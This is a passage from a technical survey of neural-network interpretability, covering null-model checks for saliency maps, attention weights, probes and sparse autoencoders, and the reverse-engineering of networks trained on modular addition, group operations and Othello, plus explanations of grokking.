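Goodfire checked attribution graphs against a mechanism that researchers already understood. Researchers can also test a method on a system that certainly has no mechanism to find. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis of the time, the signal at some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations.

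The false positives arose because the standard analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in an MRI brain scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 500 of them. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

The salmon served as a null model. Anything a method reports there is a false alarm, so a result from a living brain counts only if it clearly exceeds what the method finds in the salmon. For neural networks, the usual null model is a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about film reviews, several patterns in the activations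 correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. Probes are a harder case because a random network's activations still contain much of the information in the text.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures.

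*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. But the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. The group also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. For these networks, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a neural network.

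Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Their maps of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. In MNIST images, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit stays visible.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced these results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, and then the two maps agree even if the method works. They therefore built tasks with a known right answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso.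 Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

Guided backpropagation clearly does depend on the model for some tasks, so the claim that it ignores the model is too broad. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo's group had shown to be risky. Their finding also doesn't help someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs, where the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. A convincing picture is therefore not good evidence that an explanation is correct. Yona and Greenfeld add that passing the check proves little, because both methods pass it on suitable tasks.

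### Is attention an explanation?

Before transformers took over, many text classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers $h_t$ at each word. An attention mechanism then combined these lists into a weighted average,

$$h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and the classifier made its prediction from $h$. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and took the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

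In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested in two ways whether attention weights show which words a model's prediction depends on. First, they ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, film reviews averaged about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, while posts about hockey and baseball averaged around 0.1. Second, they looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with no real change in the output.

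A likely reason is that each $h_t$ in a recurrent network can contain information from the whole text. If every $h_t$ were the same, any set of weights would give the same average. When Jain and Wallace tried a simpler model that processes each word on its own, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiment lacked baselines. They trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two news-topic tasks, these did almost as well as models with learned attention, scoring 0.960 against 0.964 on one task. If attention contributes nothing to a task, changing it should have no effect. They also trained eight models from different random starts and found that, for patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between models.

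Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, so no single model might ever produce them. They instead trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the weights usually couldn't move as far as before without changing the predictions. Next they gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights do contain information about which words matter. On one medical task, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

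The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. They think attention can still offer a plausible account, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later overview of the dispute found that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task.

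The claim that attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction has held up only in a weaker form, that they are a rough guide for some models and tasks. The apparent name movers in Pythia 1B, which Xu picked out by their attention patterns, show that attention can also mislead in transformers.

### What a probe learns by itself

A probe can score well because the activations contain a property or because the probe learned the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the second effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize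 the label of each word.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network also learns the random labels almost perfectly, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the difference between its scores on the real task and on the random labels. Limiting the neural network to 10 hidden neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because the word itself is harder to identify from that layer.

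A weakness of control tasks is that their scores depend on the activations as well as the probe, since a probe can memorize a label for "dog" only if it can identify the word from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a related objection after a new kind of probe reached 74% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure ranked this probe as the least selective in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and found that this approach needs less tuning of the probe.

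Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they worry about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

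Random networks give another baseline, and it can be more demanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. If $k$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 100 random copies of the network for comparison, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01. Every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Much of this information is already in the words themselves, and a random network passes it on.

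The same test did less damage to a 2024 claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes to argue that language models represent where places are in the world. In Pythia 160M, a linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the probe did clearly better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones. So the later layers add something, but less than a comparison with guessing suggests. The embeddings are also learned in training, so the result is more relevant to where the model stores geographic information than to whether it has any.

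None of these baselines shows that a model uses what a probe finds. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read the category of an object from many brain areas but only some of those areas predict how people categorize it.

### A neuron with three meanings

The inputs that most activate a neuron depend on the dataset being searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the inputs that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who searched only one of these datasets would have had reason to label the neuron confidently.

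The group also repeated the search with random directions in activation space as a null model. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each set of ten top sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. The neurons they examined averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

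Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, but they come from a different part of the space in each collection.

Bolukbasi's result shows that a clear pattern in one dataset does not necessarily reveal what a neuron means. It is weaker evidence about the MLP neurons that Cammarata and others studied in 2026, because Bolukbasi's "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, which are more like coordinates of the residual stream. The advice to test a label on several datasets applies to both kinds of neuron.

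### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 entries per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in a text activate the entry.

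In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed both versions' activations about equally well. In a further control, each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell to about chance, which shows that the scoring procedure was working.

In random models, however, most entries were active on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, entries in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most passages, and that random layers largely preserve this sparsity. An SAE could then recover individual words, which a language model can easily describe. They showed with toy models that this is possible, but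 left open whether it is the cause.

Bricken's group had earlier found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smallest models that narrowed with model size. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap's group replies that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once), need not be rare.

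The paper was originally titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its newer title makes a more careful claim about the metrics, and that claim is well supported for these models. A high score means that someone can describe when an entry is active, not that the model learned a concept. Steering experiments such as Golden Gate Claude are unaffected because they test how an entry affects a trained model's output.

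### Two circuits that pass the same test

A random baseline can't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a network that has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

Suppose one researcher ablates $B$ by setting it to zero. The output is still right for both inputs, so the researcher reports that the circuit consists of $A$. Another ablates $A$ and reports that the circuit consists of $B$. Both circuits are 100% faithful and as small as possible. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are symmetric and therefore equally simple.

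More interventions do help. If the researchers force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the account based on $B$ alone predicts 0. For each value of $X$, they can leave the network alone or force one of the two parts to 0 or 1, which gives ten cases in total. Each one-part circuit is wrong in two of them, and only the circuit with both parts is right in all ten.

Researchers can agree on a network's parts and still disagree about its algorithm. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. One part, $P$, is 1 if at least one switch is on, and another, $Q$, is 1 if both are. The last step could be "$P$ and not $Q$" or "$P$ and $Q$ differ". Both rules give the right answer for every combination of $P$ and $Q$ that the switches can produce. They give different answers only when $P$ is 0 and $Q$ is 1, which never happens in normal use. A researcher can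 create that case by patching, but then has to decide how much it matters.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched for every mechanistic explanation of networks small enough to check exhaustively. They tried both common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for parts of the network that match it. Both produced many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, and many circuits remained even when the group required them to be small as well as faithful. Some random networks also had explanations that passed.

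In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups are a real example of redundant routes like $A$ and $B$. Larger networks probably have many such routes, though nobody can search these networks exhaustively to count them. A faithful, minimal circuit therefore need not be the model's only mechanism, but a circuit like Wang's can still be one correct description of how the model works.

### Explanations as estimates

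*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation the way a statistician treats an estimate from a sample. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

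where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen range, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far this is from the network's actual answer. With the ten cases above as the questions, the circuit with only $A$ has an error of 0.2 and the full circuit has an error of 0.

Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty, compare it with the error on null models, and list every explanation that fits equally well instead of choosing one. Much of this takes little compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and a researcher can often use a simpler null model, such as rotating the activations at one layer. Shi's comparison of circuits with random ones already comes close to this practice.

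The paper acknowledges most of the proposal's limits. Beating a network with random weights is an easy test to pass. More precise error bars don't help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well. Researchers can also pick questions that favour their preferred explanation, and the framework only requires them to disclose this choice. The framework isn't meant for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. The hardest problem is finding interventions that distinguish the candidate explanations. With $A$ and $B$ it was obvious which parts to force, but in a large model a redundant route may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers may not know it exists.

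## Fully reverse-engineered small networks: modular addition, groups and Othello

Researchers are less likely to miss a redundant route in a network small enough to run on every possible input. They have trained many such networks on tasks with known mathematics, hoping to write out the complete algorithm. The resulting explanations are among the most detailed of any trained networks, but most have changed since they first appeared, usually because the original left a step unexplained.

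### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it does this using angles.

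For modulus 5, imagine the numbers 0 to 4 spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of 2. The network finds this answer by giving every candidate $c$ a score:

$$\cos\big(72^\circ \times (a+b-c)\big).$$

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so to add two angles $x$ and $y$ it needs an identity such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Nanda and colleagues thought the attention and MLP layers together did this multiplication.

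With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes, or frequencies, and adds the scores. For modulus 5, a second circle with steps of 144 degrees gives the neighbours −0.81 and the other two wrong answers 0.31. The right answer then totals 2 and every wrong answer −0.5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

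A sum of such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%. This evidence is better than the evidence for any circuit in GPT-2, but the tests mostly concern the neurons' inputs and outputs and don't show how the neurons do the multiplication.

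### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a network that does modular addition without multiplication. They named the algorithm described above the "clock". They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed. The fixed version can only add the two inputs' positions before they reach the neurons, which amounts to finding the point halfway between them.

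The midpoint between the two numbers on the circle is enough to find the answer. For example, three pairs add up to 2 modulo 5. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim at 72 degrees, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is in the same direction but only 0.31 of the way out, and the midpoint of 3 and 4 is on the opposite side, 0.81 of the way out. All three lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest one. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. Finding the right slice requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$.

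The pizza algorithm is weakest at the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. Two numbers on nearly opposite sides have a midpoint close to the centre, so the network should be less confident about their sum. The pizza's logits should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are, unlike the clock's. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The standard transformer behaved more like a clock. Networks with partly fixed attention switched from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern as attention became more flexible, and some seemed to combine both.

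The comparison covered only the networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and in deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the group did not work out how those networks add.

Neither group had explained the neurons themselves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did this for pizza networks. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, in the way a student estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a+b$ and $\gamma$ the angle of a candidate answer, then

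$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\varphi)\big)\cos(\gamma+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta-\gamma).$$

Each neuron supplies the rectangle for one value of $\varphi$, and the values in a trained network are spread almost evenly. The right-hand side is the clock's score multiplied by two thirds, so neurons that never multiply two inputs can still produce it. The researchers confirmed the pattern in 150 more transformers and found that a second set of frequencies, double the first, compensates for the weak spot. This explains why the logits of some supposed pizzas had looked more like a clock's.

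### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same method. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from a few remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 14, for instance, only 7 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3 and 2 after division by 5. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can do something similar. Neurons of each frequency respond to a different set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

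If this is correct, a network needs only a few frequencies, and the number should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They could also replace neurons with the waves their theory predicts without lowering accuracy, in networks with up to four layers and under a wide range of training settings. But because the template covers both the clock and the pizza, it doesn't specify the details of how any particular network works. They also could not explain why MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while those with an extra layer or trainable embeddings learn only a handful.

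Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, much the same team, made a stronger claim in December 2025 in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took two networks that Zhong's team had published, one a clock and the other a pizza, and looked at the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. On a true clock, these should lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled the same disc, as the pizza predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The team also compared hundreds of other circuits and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The two published networks are not identical, since Zhong's measurements show that their logits depend to different degrees on the distance between the numbers being added, but this now looks like a difference of degree.

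The central claim of Nanda and colleagues has held. Networks trained on modular addition usually represent numbers by a few frequencies and add up cosines to score the answers. The researchers' account of the step in between, where the network multiplies sines and cosines, is best classed as "mechanism replaced".

Work on modular multiplication needed a different kind of correction. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies about equally, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this even spread was an artifact of the measurement, because the usual Fourier transform suits addition and not multiplication. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 is $2^0$, 2 is $2^1$, 4 is $2^2$ and 3 is $2^3$.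 To multiply 3 by 4, we can add their exponents, 3 and 2. The sum is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is $2^1 = 2$. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, they found only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding on circles again.

### Three explanations of shuffling five cards

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set whose elements combine by a fixed rule and in which every element can be undone by another. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called $S_5$, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Three teams trained very similar networks to combine shuffles, and each team explained them differently.

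Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock. Mathematicians can represent each element $a$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining elements. For modular addition, these are the matrices that rotate a circle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

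$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If $c$ is right, the two matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace.

A finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices that can't be broken down into smaller ones. In the main $S_5$ network, two of these accounted for almost all of the embeddings and 85% of the variation in the logits. Removing the larger one's $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the product of $a$ and $b$, from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. However, $\rho(ab)$ made up only 11% of the variation in most of the neurons, which mainly reflected $a$ and $b$ separately. As with the clock, the explanation did not cover how the neurons multiply.

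Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and found no matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number. They thought the neurons check where individual cards end up. To test whether two shuffles together move the first card to fifth place, for example, a neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places where the card might be after the first shuffle. It takes the value of the card's place and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fifth. If the two places are the same, the result is zero and the first card ends up fifth.

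If the result is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the logits of the answers in which the first card ends up fifth. If it is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so other neurons must cover those cases. This account implies that the network should work better with an absolute value in place of the ReLU, because the neuron would then respond to both signs. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 trained networks. Accuracy was perfect, and the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

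The sets of shuffles in this explanation, such as all those that move the first card to second place, are called cosets. More than 99% of the neurons responded at least somewhat uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup, and most did so almost exactly. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrices was equally consistent with cosets, and said they could not reproduce the rest.

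In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described single neurons but had missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron permute its corners. For the most common representation in the $S_5$ networks, the set has five vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This also explains why two representations with matrices of the same size turned up at very different rates in the first paper, since the rarer one needs at least 100 neurons.

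Wu and colleagues measured how complete each explanation was by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, a method they took from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead over the other answers in that network. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ, at most, from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on every input where the lead is larger than this possible difference, so its accuracy is at least the share of such inputs. Anything the explanation leaves out increases the possible difference and weakens the guarantee.

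| Basis for the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half of the 100 networks and zero for the other half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks really did depart from their explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. They would not have known this without the zero scores. A score of zero is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because researchers have to translate an informal explanation into a proof by hand and may do it badly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own coset proof.

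They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Interventions had therefore seemed to confirm an account that was at best partial, in a setting where the researchers could test every input. This is a reason to be cautious about circuits in language models, where tests are usually less thorough.

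*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since proved the claim that each neuron works with a single irreducible representation, for an idealized form of training on any finite group. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out only after training which representations a network uses, and these vary with the random initialization. The matrix-multiplication step counts as "mechanism replaced". The networks do use cosets, but cosets don't fully explain how they work, and the third explanation fits only about half of the $S_5$ networks trained for that study.

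### A board inside a sequence model

Othello is a harder test because the network has to track the state of a board that is never in its input. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on millions of games written only as lists of moves, such as "D3, C5". It learned to produce legal moves almost without error, and the group asked whether it represents the board.

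Linear probes suggested that the Othello model mostly did not represent the board, since they misread about 20% of the squares, hardly better than probes on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer misread only 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. They also changed the model's activations until the probe read a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The model then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach it, which indicates that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

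In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg confirmed that the model represents the board, but showed that the representation is linear, contrary to the earlier claim. The earlier probes had looked for black and white, but the model tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. Suppose a square has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn has the value 1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour is then the product of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board.

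Neither study showed how the model computes the state of the board. In 2024, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined the model's neurons and found many narrow rules, each about a few squares, which they called a bag of heuristics. A typical rule might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square and the next two squares are in a certain state, the disc on the nearer of the two has flipped. The model seems to have learned many such special cases that together are nearly always right, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board.

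In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested how such models generalize when they learn something new. They trained Othello models further on small tasks whose answers depended on the board, then checked whether the models treated two games alike when both had led to the same board. Often the models didn't, and they were more likely to group boards that had the same legal next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently. When a model trained to reconstruct the board got it wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense, because the original training had rewarded only predicting legal moves.

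People disagree about whether the model has a "world model", partly because they mean different things by the phrase. The model represents the board accurately and uses that representation to choose moves. It does not seem to have a general rule for updating the representation, or to rely on it when learning a new task. The probes and interventions of 2022 and 2023 showed only that the model has the representation and uses it to choose moves, although many readers took them as evidence of a general update rule and of reuse on new tasks too.

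### Why the jump comes late

The networks that add numbers and combine shuffles often fit their training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get almost everything right. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this pattern grokking in 2022. Nanda and colleagues saw it in a network trained on 30% of the possible sums. The network soon fit the training examples perfectly, but its test accuracy got close to 100% only around the 10,000th pass through the data.

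"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" used knowledge of the final algorithm to look for it earlier in training. The paper measured how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and how badly it would do on the training data without them. Both measures changed steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400 through the training data, while test accuracy barely moved. The network was building the circular algorithm during this period, but its memorized answers still interfered. Then the memorized part shrank and test accuracy jumped. The finding that gradual progress precedes the jump has held, and Chughtai's team saw the same three phases (memorization, building the algorithm and removing the memorized answers) in $S_5$.

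Researchers disagree more about the cause. Nanda and colleagues attributed the change to weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorized table, so weight decay should favour it. The change came later with less weight decay, and never came without weight decay or a similar constraint.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea further in 2023. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data above which the rule needs smaller weights than memorizing does. They made two predictions from this. A network that has already grokked should forget the rule if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on close to the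 critical amount should make a late jump to only partial accuracy. They then found both effects in experiments. These are the most impressive tests of any explanation of grokking, because the researchers predicted the effects before anyone had looked for them.

But weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small network trained by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, also grokked. In their view, the network first fits the data using the features it started with (theorists call this lazy training) and only later learns features suited to the task. Multiplying the network's output by a constant changes how soon feature learning begins. When they varied this constant, the delay before the network generalized changed as they had predicted. Vimal Thilak and colleagues separately proposed that an instability in the optimizer, which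 they call the slingshot mechanism, can cause grokking without explicit weight decay.

In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues convincingly attributed the failure of Nanda's networks to grok without weight decay to rounding by the computer. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 17 higher, its probability differs from 1 by about $4\times10^{-8}$, which is too small a difference for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the network almost stops learning from that example. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that avoids this problem, networks grokked without weight decay. They also removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, which made the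 delay before grokking much shorter.

Weight decay remains central to accounts of the standard setup. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, with the random starting weights determining which one wins. Weight decay then prunes the losing frequencies, leaving a clean solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that both the strength of weight decay and the way it enters the optimizer matter. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) notes that networks trained on a larger share of the possible sums generalize without the characteristic delay.

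These explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. Grokking seems to require a quick way to fit the training data, a slower way that also works on new data, and something that keeps training moving from the first to the second. Kumar's account explains why the second way is slow, Varma's explains why weight decay favours it, and Prieto's explains why training can stall before reaching it. A theory cited in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) combines Kumar's and Varma's accounts, with weight decay as the cause of feature learning. The original claim that grokking needs weight decay or a similar constraint now applies only to networks that would otherwise stall. Researchers disagree about which cause matters most outside small arithmetic tasks. Nanda and colleagues could follow the hidden progress only because they already knew which five frequencies to look for, and they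 had no general way to predict when the jump in performance on new data would come.

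## Mathematical theories of why networks generalize

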